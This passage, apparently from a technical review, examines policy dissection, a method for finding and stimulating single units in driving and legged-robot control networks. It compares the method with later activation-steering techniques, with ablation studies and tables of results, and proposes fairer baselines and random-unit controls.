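In normal driving $z = s$, so the car settles at 8 metres per second. Holding the unit at 8 changes nothing, but holding it at 9 slows the car to 4 metres per second, and holding it at 7 speeds it up to 12. In a recording, the unit and the speed would be identical. Someone using the phase calculation would therefore set the unit high to make the car go faster, but a high value slows it down.

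*Neural dynamics of robust legged robots* (2024), from the University of Colorado Boulder, reports a similar result for a controller that makes a simulated four-legged robot, ANYmal, follow commanded speeds. The researchers switched off the controller's inputs one at a time. When they fixed the forward-speed reading at zero, the robot walked faster. Their explanation is that, because the reading stayed at zero, the controller kept increasing the robot's speed, however fast it was already moving, until it fell over.

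The braking unit in the driving policy also rises with speed, but it has the opposite effect, because setting it to a low value slows the car. This counts against the idea that the unit only carries information about speed, which the rest of the network uses to correct the speed. It isn't conclusive, because a person chose the final value after watching the car and could have reversed a wrong sign. A unit that only carries information about speed could also slow the car when set low. The policy earned reward for going fast, so it may have learned to keep the throttle pressed when its speed is already high, which usually means an open road.

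A single unit can also both track the speed and change it. Steering depends on the size and direction of the unit's effect, and a recording of the undisturbed policy doesn't measure either.

Sivashangaran, Khairnar and colleagues (2026) trained a racing policy with a similar design, using two hidden layers of 64 tanh units, in *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing*. They mapped correlations between the layers and concluded that the first extracts features of the track and the second encodes the car's dynamics. The policy receives no speed reading, so none of its units can copy one. But these correlations don't establish whether forcing a unit in the second layer would turn the wheels, or in which direction. Policy dissection provides better evidence of causation, because a person stimulates the units and sees what the car does.

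### The best of 512 candidates

The search always returns a unit, and with 512 candidates some will resemble the attribute by luck. For a rough idea of the size of this effect, suppose each episode lasts 1,000 steps. That gives about 15 windows that don't overlap, or 75 over five episodes. If each window counts as one independent observation, the correlation between speed and an unrelated unit varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{75}$, or 0.12. The largest of 512 independent values typically lies about three standard deviations above the average, so

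$$r_{\text{best}} \approx \frac{3}{\sqrt{75}} \approx 0.35.$$

Anyone who saw only the best-matching unit might mistake a correlation of 0.35 for a real connection. This calculation is only an illustration, since the frequency discrepancy is not a correlation and the 512 units are not independent. But the figure falls slowly as the number of independent candidates shrinks, and would still be about 0.26 with 50 candidates.

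In walking robots, a shared rhythm adds to the problem. In the Boulder recordings, the robot's stride quickened from about 1.8 to 2.3 cycles per second as its commanded speed rose from 0.8 to 2.0 metres per second. The activity of the network's memory units traced a loop that kept its shape but changed in size with speed. Units in such a network can therefore match the stride's frequency, and change in strength as the robot speeds up, without controlling its speed.

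The best defence of the search is that stimulating the matched units afterwards provides a second test. A unit that matched speed by luck would probably not have braked the car cleanly on 20 maps that the policy had never seen. This supports the published units more strongly than the search, because judging the search also requires knowing how many matched units failed. Li and colleagues don't report how many they tried. If they had stimulated ten and kept the four that worked, those four successes would be much weaker evidence for the search.

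### One unit or many

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) casts doubt on the assumption that each attribute has its own unit. The paper examines a network that another group had trained to find a piece of cheese in a maze. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds to positions in the maze. By looking at the grids, Mini and colleagues identified 11 channels that followed the location of the cheese.

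To check that these channels affected behaviour, they replaced the activations with ones from a different maze. They looked at the square where the agent must choose between the cheese and the top-right corner, where the cheese had always been during training. Over 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most likely move at that square in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

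They also set a single activation in one channel to +5.5, at the grid position where they wanted the agent to go. The agent often went there and ignored the real cheese, though they could not steer it to some locations. They measured control by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves that lead directly to a chosen square. Averaged over all squares in small mazes, this was 0.647 when they altered one channel and 0.695 when they altered all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network probably also tracks the cheese in ways they had not found.

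Altering one channel worked almost as well as altering 11, even though the network stores the goal redundantly. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to steer a policy through one unit. But successful steering doesn't justify calling a unit the controller of an attribute. Here, ten other channels carry the same information, and a search that returns only the best match would miss them.

The Boulder researchers approached the question from the other side, by looking for the units that a behaviour needs. Their robot recovers from a hard sideways push by swinging out its right hind leg. To find the units behind this movement, they calculated

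$$C_i = z_i \,\frac{\partial a}{\partial z_i},$$

where $z_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $a$ is the torque command for the right hind hip. The derivative measures how strongly the command responds to the unit, so $C_i$ estimates how much the unit contributes at that moment. Among the 128 outputs of the network's memory layer, four contributed very differently during a push than during normal walking. The researchers held these four at their average values, and the recovery rate fell from 100 to 42 per cent.

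Gradients worked less well on the values that the memory layer carries forward from one step to the next, so the researchers also silenced units at random. In 400 parallel trials, they silenced random units eight at a time until all 128 were off. They then compared how often the robot recovered with and without each unit. Seven units stood out, and silencing only those seven cut recovery to 3 per cent. When the researchers silenced units at random or in order of their gradients, recovery didn't fall that far until nearly all 128 were off. For one group of memory values, silencing units in gradient order did less damage than silencing them at random. A sensible rule for choosing units can therefore do worse than chance, which is a strong reason to include random units in any test of frequency matching.

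Stimulating a unit shows that it can change a behaviour, but finding out whether the policy needs that unit requires ablation. Li and colleagues report no ablation of the speed unit. One test would be to hold the unit at its average value and see whether the car still slows for bends and speeds up on straights. If it does, the policy can control speed through other units and doesn't need the matched one, though stimulating that unit is still a useful way to change the car's speed.

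A matched unit may cause the behaviour in some situations but not in others. When the Boulder researchers switched off the robot's reading of how fast it was rolling sideways, they saw no effect on ordinary walking, but recovery from a push fell to 12 per cent. Switching off the speed unit on an empty road could likewise show no effect, even if the unit matters in traffic.

### Forcing a unit beyond its normal range

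The braking unit is set to −20, far outside a tanh unit's range, so the car's response shows how the rest of the network reacts to a value it never received in training. That is enough to make a brake key work, but it is weaker evidence about what the unit does in normal driving.

There are gentler ways to intervene. The Boulder researchers held units at their average activity, and Mini and colleagues copied in activity from another maze. In *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent* (2019), Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues did both kinds of experiment on one simulated animal. Its network has a core layer that processes sensory input and one or more policy layers that produce movement, with 128 units in each layer. In one task, the rodent has to tap a ball, wait 800 milliseconds and tap it again.

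Merel and colleagues ranked units by how much their activity changed during one of the rodent's characteristic movements, such as a spinning jump. They then silenced groups of units by holding their activity at its average. Silencing 64 units in the final policy layer disrupted the jump. Silencing core units usually left the jump intact, though the rodent sometimes missed its target.

They then tried to evoke a spin by overwriting the units in a layer with the average sequence of activity from natural spins. This sometimes made the rodent spin in the middle of the tapping task. It worked more reliably in layers close to the output, and its success also depended on the animal's posture and what it was doing at the time. In the core, this rarely produced spins but occasionally set off dashes.

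Realistic activity therefore doesn't guarantee a reliable effect, which partly justifies the cruder override. A constant value of −20 may work in more situations because the network can't easily counteract it. The rodent results also suggest that the choice of layer may matter. The released driving map probably uses only units in the first hidden layer, the one farther from the output, though the difference may be small in such a shallow network.

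Reversing the sign of an intervention does not always reverse its effect. In the maze policy, Mini and colleagues recorded the difference in activations between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting this difference from the network's activations made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A unit that brakes the car at −20 may likewise do little at +20, so each direction needs its own test.

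### Comparisons with random choices

Research on robot arms shows how a random control can help. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) studies large policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. It examines features instead of single units. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a list of features, few of which are active at once.

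They chose features in four ways. One ranking favoured features whose activity changed at recurring events, such as a grasp or a release. Two simpler rankings favoured features that were highly active around those events or throughout the task. The fourth method picked features at random. They then switched off the selected features one at a time and measured how often the simulated robot completed its task. The table gives average success rates in per cent for two policies, OpenVLA and π0.5.

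| Part of the policy | Unaltered | Changes at events | Active near events | Active throughout | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0 | 48.8 | 63.8 | 63.5 | 68.7 |
| π0.5 action network, layer 0 | 96.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.7 |
| π0.5 action network, layer 5 | 96.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 73.0 |
| π0.5 vision-language network, layer 0 | 96.8 | 94.7 | 95.5 | 96.0 | 96.2 |

In OpenVLA, features that changed at events mattered much more than features that were merely active, and random features didn't matter at all. In the action network of π0.5, all three rankings identified features that the policy needed, so selecting features by timing had no advantage over picking the most active ones. In π0.5's vision-language network, no selection method made much difference.

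Frequency matching could follow any of these patterns. The π0.5 result is the most relevant warning, because when an attribute has a large numerical scale, frequency matching can favour the units with the most power. Picking the unit whose activity varies most might then work just as well.

Amplifying a randomly chosen feature can also change behaviour. Jin and colleagues amplified features in layer 5 of the action network and measured how high the arm lifted a bowl. In one task, a feature from their rankings raised the lift by 7.2 centimetres at 1.5 times its normal strength. In another, a randomly sampled feature raised it by 6.1 centimetres. The robot completed the task in every trial at that setting. They sampled only three random features per task, so features that change the lift may not be rare. Shown alone, the random feature would have looked like the result of a successful search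 for a "lift feature".

Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboIRS*, found a much clearer advantage over chance. They recorded successful and failed attempts by π0.5 at 15 simulated tasks and trained a simple classifier on the network's activations to distinguish the two. They then shifted the activations along the direction the classifier used. The average success rate rose from 44.4 to 66.2 per cent, while a shift in a random direction gave 44.0. They tested only one random direction, so the comparison doesn't show how much random directions vary, but a 22-point gain from a random shift would be surprising.

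Their results also show that pushing along a direction that predicts an outcome can have the opposite effect. The classifier's direction points towards failure, but Lei and colleagues chose the sign of the push by trial, and in five of the 12 tasks that improved, pushing towards failure raised the success rate. In one of these, which required the robot to put a can of soup in a basket, success rose from 39.3 to 90.0 per cent. They suggest that the direction encodes some factor that a policy can have too much or too little of. The sign that policy dissection calculates from phase is also a prediction, so it needs to be checked by trial too.

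### Correlated activity that passed a causal test

Correlation can still lead to the right part of a network. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the inventors of policy dissection, studied policies with memory in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*. In one task, an agent repeatedly solved the same maze while seeing only the squares next to it. They found at least ten combinations of hidden units whose activity correlated with the agent's paths at above 0.7.

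In a randomised network constrained to produce the same actions, the correlations fell sharply after the first three combinations. A few strong correlations with behaviour can therefore arise without any learning, and policy dissection has no baseline to account for this. One could feed the recorded observations through an untrained copy of the driving network and run the frequency match on it. If its smallest discrepancy were as small as the trained network's, the match would not be evidence that training had created a speed unit.

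To test for causation, they inserted memory states from agents that had already learned the best path. When they kept only the most strongly correlated combinations of units and randomised everything else, the agent typically settled on the best path in about 50 steps instead of 250. When they randomised only those combinations, the advantage disappeared. Together, the tests strongly suggest that the correlated activity guided the agent. But each combination involved many units, so the result supports using correlation to find a group of units, not a single one.

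### Stimulating every unit

The driving policy is small enough to test the search directly. One could stimulate all 512 units in turn, not just the matched unit, and rank them by their effects on speed and yaw rate. The published driving map has no yaw-rate unit, so one would first have to run the frequency match with yaw rate as an attribute.

The test would start from 100 saved moments of driving that include straights, bends and traffic. From each moment, the program would run the policy for 30 steps (three seconds) with unit $i$ held at a high value, and again from the same moment with it held at a low value. The effect of the unit on attribute $j$ is the average difference:

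$$E_i^j = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{k=1}^{100}\Big(\bar{s}^{\,j}_k(i,\text{high}) - \bar{s}^{\,j}_k(i,\text{low})\Big),$$

where $\bar{s}^{\,j}_k$ is the average of the attribute over the 30 steps that follow moment $k$. The high and low values should come from the unit's own recordings, for example its 95th and 5th percentiles. A second run with values such as 20 and −20 would show whether the ranking changes when the override is far outside the normal range.

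The full test takes about 3.1 million steps (512 × 2 × 100 × 30), or roughly 100 of the 30,000-step batches that Li and colleagues used to train the policy with PPO, so the amount of computation is no obstacle. The test also needs no human driver, so the result doesn't depend on a driver's skill.

The next step is to find the matched unit's rank, ignoring the sign of the effect. If frequency matching were no better than a random draw, the matched unit would have about a 5 per cent chance of being among the 26 strongest. One policy gives only one rank per attribute, so the test needs several policies from separate training runs. With ten policies, random draws would put three or more of the ten units in their policies' top 26 only about 1 per cent of the time.

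The same data would allow a comparison with other ways of choosing a unit:

- the unit with the highest correlation with the attribute, allowing for a delay
- the unit with the largest gradient on throttle or steering
- the unit whose activity varies most
- the frequency match after standardising the signals, since the original match depends on their scale.

The ranking should also account for side effects. A unit that slows the car by 3 metres per second without changing its yaw rate is a better brake than one that slows it by 4 and steers it into the kerb. Dividing each effect by the attribute's normal variation would put speed and yaw rate on a common scale, making it easier to look for units with a large effect on one and a small effect on the other.

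If the matched units ranked near the top and units chosen by simpler methods did not, that would be good evidence for frequency matching. If plain correlation or the gradient did equally well, the spectrograms would be unnecessary. If a matched unit ranked in the middle, that would mean the published brake works because a strong push on almost any unit can slow the car. If dozens of units had similar, clean effects on speed, any of them could serve as the brake, but there would be no reason to call one of them the speed unit.

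## Policy dissection compared with later ways of locating and steering behaviour

No published study appears to have tested a new method against policy dissection. *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) cites it only as an example of explainable AI for shared control. The UCLA students who reran the driving policy added commands to it but made no comparison with another method. The steering methods published in 2026 were tested against other methods, so there are no scores comparing them with policy dissection. A comparison has to rest on how each method finds its units, how it changes them and what its inventors measured.

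### Explaining single units

Wang and colleagues start with each unit and look for the conditions under which it is active, which is the reverse of policy dissection, where the search starts with an attribute and looks for a unit. They record the unit's activation together with the true state of the environment, then train a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no tests on the state, to predict the activation. Each path through the tree describes a situation. For a driving policy, one path might be "speed above 60 km/h and left edge less than 2 metres away". A second model maps the activation back to a path, so a person can tell what the policy is doing from the unit alone.

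A tree can describe combinations and thresholds that a single attribute can't express, and it doesn't require the behaviour to be rhythmic. But it predicts a unit's activation from the state at the same time step, so it could miss a unit whose effect builds up later, as when a car's speed lags behind its throttle. The method also never stimulates a unit, so it explains when a unit is active but doesn't test what the unit does.

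Its most useful idea for policy dissection is a score for how far the best unit is ahead of the runner-up. Leaving out a correction for decision paths that overlap, the score for path $P_k$ is

$$\text{gap}_k = \frac{I(z^{\text{best}};P_k) - I(z^{\text{second}};P_k)}{H(P_k)}.$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about whether the policy is on that path, and $H$ is the total uncertainty about the path. A gap near 1 means that one unit carries the information alone, and a gap near 0 means that at least two units carry it equally well. For fully connected networks, the average gap was 0.30 on classical control tasks such as balancing a pendulum and 0.18 on locomotion tasks. The smaller gap in locomotion is a warning for a method that picks one unit per attribute in a walking robot. Anyone running policy dissection could report a similar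 figure, the difference between the smallest and second-smallest frequency discrepancies.

*Compositional Concept-based Neuron-level Interpretability For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also explains individual units, both in policy networks and in value networks, which estimate future reward. It matches units to logical combinations of simpler concepts, so a label might be "near the left edge and not braking". Such labels could help someone predict side effects. For example, if the braking unit also responded to the left edge, stimulating it might be riskier in the left lane.

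### Learned edits for a group of quadrotors

Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, steer a policy that flies eight simulated quadrotors (four-rotor drones) around obstacles to their goals. Some of the same researchers had developed latent activation editing in 2025, which changed a navigation policy's activations to make its flights safer. The 2026 method extends this by learning its edits from a reward for whatever new behaviour a person wants, without changing the original policy's weights.

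The method edits a layer of 30 activations, the first place where the network combines information about the robot itself, its neighbours and the obstacles. A sparse autoencoder rewrites these activations as features. Das and colleagues then correlate each feature with a measure of the desired behaviour, such as velocity, in several separate portions of the recordings. The score of feature $j$ is

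$$S_j = \operatorname{mean}_s |\rho_{j,s}| - \operatorname{std}_s |\rho_{j,s}|,$$

where $\rho_{j,s}$ is the correlation in portion $s$. Subtracting the standard deviation penalises features that correlate strongly in some portions and weakly in others. Policy dissection averages its discrepancy over five episodes without such a penalty, though it would be easy to add one.

Finally, a small steering policy learns by reinforcement learning how to change the selected features. At each time step, it multiplies each selected feature by one number and adds another:

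$$\ell'_j = m_j\,\ell_j + c_j.$$

Both $m_j$ and $c_j$ depend on the current situation, unlike the constant value that usually overwrites a matched unit.

In one task, each robot had to follow a velocity that changed during the flight. Learned editing reduced the average error from 0.322 to 0.085 metres per second, while the share of episodes without a collision fell slightly, from 99.0 to 98.7 per cent. In another task, groups of four robots had to fly in a square. The error in the distances between them, as a fraction of the target distances, fell from 0.280 to 0.086, and the share of episodes without a collision again fell slightly, from 99.5 to 98.5 per cent. Both results are averages over 1,000 simulated environments. Das and colleagues also ran the formation method on small real quadrotors, while Li and colleagues tested policy dissection only in simulation.

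The baseline most similar to policy dissection shifts the activations by a fixed amount along one feature. It reduced the velocity error only to 0.305. In the formation task, it raised the error to 0.466, and only 22.3 per cent of episodes ended without a collision. These results are poor, but a constant shift could not follow a changing velocity even with the best choice of feature. A PID controller acting on a matched unit could adjust to the error at every step without any training. That version of policy dissection would be a much stronger test of whether the learned steering policy is worth training.

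Velocity tracking would suit policy dissection because the three components of velocity are easy to record. The formation task would be harder because the formation error is always positive, so it measures how far the robots are from a square but not which way to move one of them. A person would have to find units for signed attributes, such as how far a robot is ahead of its neighbour, and run a controller for each.

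Policy dissection could also help explain one of Das and colleagues' results. They removed the sparse autoencoder and let the steering policy edit all 30 activations directly. The formation error rose to 0.797, and only 12.7 per cent of robots reached their goals safely. They conclude that editing a few selected features is better than editing the full layer. But the test removed both the autoencoder and the selection, so either could account for the difference. Letting the steering policy edit only a few units matched by policy dissection would keep the selection without the autoencoder. If the robots flew well, the autoencoder would be unnecessary for this task.

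### Neurons chosen by the words they promote

Vision-language-action models, such as the OpenVLA policy in the ablation tests above, are built from language models, so their neurons can be labelled in a way that those of a small control network cannot. When a neuron in a feed-forward layer is active, it adds a fixed vector to the numbers passing through the model. Multiplying that vector by the model's output matrix shows which words it makes more likely. Häon, Stocking and colleagues used this method in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) to pick neurons linked to ideas such as speed and direction, then held them at a constant value to steer the robot.

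Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, argue against steering with a constant value because the right amount of steering changes during a task. For example, an arm may need to rise on its way to a microwave, then come down to put a mug inside. They search for neurons whose associated words are close in meaning to "up", "down", "left", "right", "forward" and "backward". A person removes those with mixed meanings, which leaves ten. A controller then sets their activations at every step. One version is a PID controller, which Li and colleagues had already applied to a single matched unit in 2022. The other is a small policy trained by reinforcement learning separately for each task.

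Babu and colleagues tested both methods on OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model, using four sets of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. Without steering, the robot completed 71.37 per cent of tasks. Holding the neurons at 20 reduced this to 27.37 per cent when the aim was to raise the arm and 1.8 per cent when it was to move the arm faster. With the learned controller, the robot completed 73.88 and 76.12 per cent of tasks, respectively.

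However, the learned controller hardly changed the behaviour it was meant to steer. It was supposed to raise the arm, but the average height changed by less than 1 per cent in three sets of tasks and fell by 3 per cent in the fourth. Average speed changed by less than 2 per cent in every set. Babu and colleagues point out that averages include long periods when the arm has to be low or still. But their measure of how high the arm stayed, and for how long, rose by less than 8 per cent in three sets and fell in the fourth. Much of the high success rate may reflect weak steering.

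The constant value also looks worse at 20 than at lower settings. Average success was 71.25 per cent with the neurons held at 10 for height, and 71.63 per cent with them held at 5 for speed. These settings had small and inconsistent effects on the movement too, so the LIBERO results don't clearly favour either approach.

A separate test on tasks from BridgeData V2, a robot dataset, gives better evidence that feedback helps. The learned controller raised average speed from 16.93 to 21.38 centimetres per second and the success rate from 40 to 48.9 per cent. A constant value of 20 gave a higher average speed of 25.18 centimetres per second, but the success rate fell to 14.9 per cent.

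Babu and colleagues also doubt that a single neuron can control speed directly in a model that sees only the current moment, since speed depends on how things change over time. This objection applies less to the policies that Li and colleagues dissected, because the driving policy receives the vehicle's speed as an input and the A1 robot's policy receives measurements from three successive steps.

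### Building a steering vector from reward

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, avoid having to find a unit that resembles the behaviour. A person supplies a temporary reward for the behaviour they want, and the method works out which change in the activations would make well-rewarded actions more likely. For recordings of the policy's own behaviour, the steering vector is

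$$v = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(G_t - b(o_t)\big)\,\nabla_h \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t)\Big].$$

The gradient $\nabla_h \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t)$ is the direction in which shifting the activations $h$ makes the action $a_t$ more likely, given the observation $o_t$. $G_t$ is the total reward that followed, usually with later rewards counting for less, and $b(o_t)$ is a baseline, such as the reward expected from that observation. The vector $v$ moves towards making an action more likely if it turned out better than expected, and less likely if it turned out worse. The program then adds $\alpha v$ to the activations at every step, where $\alpha$ is the strength.

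Poupart and colleagues first tested this on a small grid with two routes to a goal. The unsteered policy took the upper route with probability 0.43. Steering towards that route raised the probability to 0.82, and steering towards the lower route raised its probability from 0.57 to 0.83. Three methods that compare activations from good and bad examples had little effect, as did a random shift.

Their explanation for these failures also applies to policy dissection. A network without memory has the same activations whenever it receives the same observation. Suppose a driving policy chooses its actions partly at random and sometimes passes a cone on the left, sometimes on the right. Its activations just before the choice are the same either way, so recordings of that moment can't reveal which unit to change to make it go left. The activations differ only after the car has begun to move, when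 they may reflect the result of the choice. Frequency matching is therefore poorly suited to a choice that a policy makes once, and better suited to quantities it adjusts all the time, such as speed or yaw rate.

Policy dissection has nothing to match in chess, since a position has no speed or rhythm. Poupart and colleagues built separate steering vectors for three tactics, using 40 puzzles for each, and all three made the correct moves in new puzzles more likely. These gains remained when they added all three vectors at once. Fine-tuning, which changes the network's weights, produced similar gains but used 663,552 numbers, compared with 1,152 for the three vectors together.

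The results in simulated football were less consistent. Steering one team policy towards passing raised its completed passes from 6.0 to 29.8 per match, while a random shift with the same effect on the action probabilities left them at 5.6. But when Poupart and colleagues steered four team policies towards three behaviours each, using recordings of each policy's own play, the average count of the desired behaviour rose in only five of the 12 cases. One policy's completed passes fell from 70.2 to 28.2 when it was steered towards passing. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since each case had only five matches and results varied widely between matches, but the method clearly doesn't work for every policy and goal.

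### Directions learned without labels

*Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies by Steering Them* (2026) learns a dictionary of steering directions from existing data, without a reward or a list of attributes. It learns the dictionary once for each robot policy and reuses the directions across tasks. These policies refine random noise into a chunk of movement over several steps, and the method adds the same direction at every step.

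This kind of steering can only change how likely the policy is to choose movements it could already produce. Policy dissection doesn't have this limit, because it can force a unit far outside its normal range. That may help it produce unusual movements such as Cassie's backflip, but it also makes the results harder to predict.

### The methods side by side

All these methods leave the policy's weights unchanged. They differ mainly in what a person has to supply and how much training the steering needs.

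| Method | Labels or signals needed | Units involved | Change to activations | Extra training | Policies tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy dissection | Logged attributes | One per attribute | Constant, or set by a PID controller | None | Driving and walking policies with state inputs |
| Decision trees | Logged states | Each unit separately | None | A tree and a classifier for each unit | Small control networks |
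| Logical concepts | Defined concepts | Each unit separately | None | Matching only | Policy and value networks |
| Closed-loop affine editing | Logged behaviour measures and a reward | Several sparse-autoencoder features | Depends on the situation | An autoencoder, then a steering policy for each behaviour | Quadrotor navigation |
| Closed-loop neuron control | Direction words and a target value | Ten neurons | Depends on the situation | None with PID, or a controller for each task | Vision-language-action models |
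| Policy gradient steering | Actions scored by a reward | All units in the chosen layers | Fixed offset | One gradient estimate | Gridworld, chess and football |
| Dictionary of directions | Existing data without labels | Many at once | Fixed during each call to the policy | A dictionary for each policy | Generalist robot policies |

### What policy dissection offers as a baseline

Policy dissection is attractive as a baseline mainly because it needs only five episodes of recordings and no training. For each attribute, it produces the position of one unit and one number. The added complexity of training an autoencoder and a steering policy is hard to justify if the resulting method can't outperform this baseline. Anyone can also see exactly what policy dissection changes, which isn't true of a vector spread across hundreds of units.

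The search takes five episodes, but a person must also spend time finding suitable strengths. Trying ten strengths in three episodes each would take another 30 episodes. A report of the baseline should therefore count the episodes used for both the search and the tuning.

A comparison that uses policy dissection as a baseline should also name the version of the method. Besides the frequency discrepancy, the March 2023 revision changed the phase calculation, which now uses the frequency at which the attribute has the most power. The two versions could therefore select different units and give different signs.

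### The limits on its scope

Li and colleagues tested policy dissection only on continuous control tasks in which the policy receives a list of measurements. They leave discrete actions and convolutional networks, which process images, to future research. They also warn that the method has no theoretical guarantee of safety and that a conflict between the person and the policy could be dangerous.

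Some behaviours have no corresponding attribute. Das and colleagues faced this problem when they wanted their quadrotors to avoid surveillance cameras, which the original policy had never encountered. The policy's activations didn't directly represent the cameras, so Das and colleagues selected features related to sideways movement, velocity and distance from obstacles. The steering policy then learned from reward how to use these features, and cut the robots' exposure to the cameras by about two-thirds. Policy dissection could find units for the same attributes, but a person or another program would have to decide when to stimulate them.

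Other behaviours are measurable but have no rhythm. For example, a robot arm may lift a cup only once in an episode. The cup's height then has most of its power at the lowest frequencies, and so may any unit that changes slowly during the task. The spectrogram still shows roughly when the lift occurred, but many units may change at about that time because the robot is also gripping the cup and moving it sideways. Comparing lifts of different heights would help to separate the units that track height from the others.

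Image inputs cause a different problem. Mini and colleagues steered an image-based maze policy by overwriting one activation, but the right activation to change depends on where the person wants the agent to go. Matching each activation to a movement attribute wouldn't show which one to choose. It might work better to combine each channel's activations into one signal for the search, then choose the position within the channel separately.

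Policy dissection is also harder to apply to the policies that produce chunks of movement, because they compute each activation several times per chunk, once per refinement step. A unit therefore no longer has a single activation for each movement of the robot, and someone would have to choose one refinement step or average over all of them before calculating a spectrogram.

If a policy chooses among discrete actions by always picking the highest-scoring one, stimulating a unit doesn't visibly change the behaviour until another action's score becomes the highest, and then the behaviour changes suddenly. Li and colleagues assume a smooth relationship between a unit's output and an attribute, which doesn't describe this case well. One could still measure how the actions' scores or probabilities change, as Poupart and colleagues did in chess.

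Because of these limits, we would learn little about frequency matching from a poor score on chess or camera avoidance. Velocity tracking, driving and walking would be fairer tests.

### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison of these methods should put equal effort into choosing the strength of each. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a vector to a robot policy's activations that represents how further training had shifted them. On one set of tasks, the success rate rose from 82.8 to 88.2 per cent at a strength of 0.5 but fell to 73.2 per cent at 2. On another set, 2 was the best strength tested. Testing only one strength could therefore have shown either a gain or a loss from the same vector.

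The simplest safeguard is to try the same number of strengths for each method, choose the strength on one set of episodes, and report results on another. A PID version of policy dissection should have a similar number of trials for tuning its three constants.

A second option is to match how much each method changes the policy's actions. Poupart and colleagues measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of action probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Applied to an offset on a single unit $i$, their formula for the strength becomes

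$$\alpha_i = \sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{F_{ii}}}, \qquad F_{ii} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log \pi(a \mid o)}{\partial z_i}\right)^2\right],$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed divergence and $F_{ii}$ measures how sensitive the action probabilities are to the unit. A sensitive unit gets a small push and an insensitive one gets a large push. The formula gives a size but no sign, and it is accurate only for small changes. For a value such as −20, it would be better to run recorded observations through the network with and without stimulation and measure the divergence directly.

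The methods should also have access to the same layers. Das and colleagues made all their activation edits at one layer, so the choice of layer doesn't explain differences in their results. In Poupart and colleagues' main gridworld test, their own method could change both hidden layers, while the other activation-steering methods could change only the second. This could have given their method an advantage, although their explanation of the failures doesn't depend on it. Policy dissection normally searches every layer, so a fair test would either restrict it to the layer the other methods use or allow a choice of layer for those methods too.

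Randomly chosen features or neurons need their own row, since stimulating an arbitrary unit can also change behaviour. The main results of Das and colleagues and of Babu and colleagues have no such row, so they don't show how much the selection of features or neurons contributed. For policy dissection, the random row should average over many units. Each should be tested at as many strengths as the matched unit, positive or negative, because a person tuning the matched unit can correct a wrong sign.

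In the 2022 driving experiment, much of the improvement came from a driver who knew when to act, so a comparison of methods should not involve human steering unless the same people use every method in random order. A target that changes automatically, such as a set speed for each part of the road, removes the driver's influence and gives every method the same task.

Finally, the results should show task performance alongside the steering effect. In the formation task, Das and colleagues also tested a version that could add to features but not multiply them. Its formation error was 0.096, almost as low as the full method's 0.086, but only 76.4 per cent of its episodes were collision-free, compared with 98.5 per cent for the full method. For the driving policy, one could plot how closely the car follows the set speed against how often it crashes, with one point for each intervention strength,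 and then compare methods at the same crash rate.
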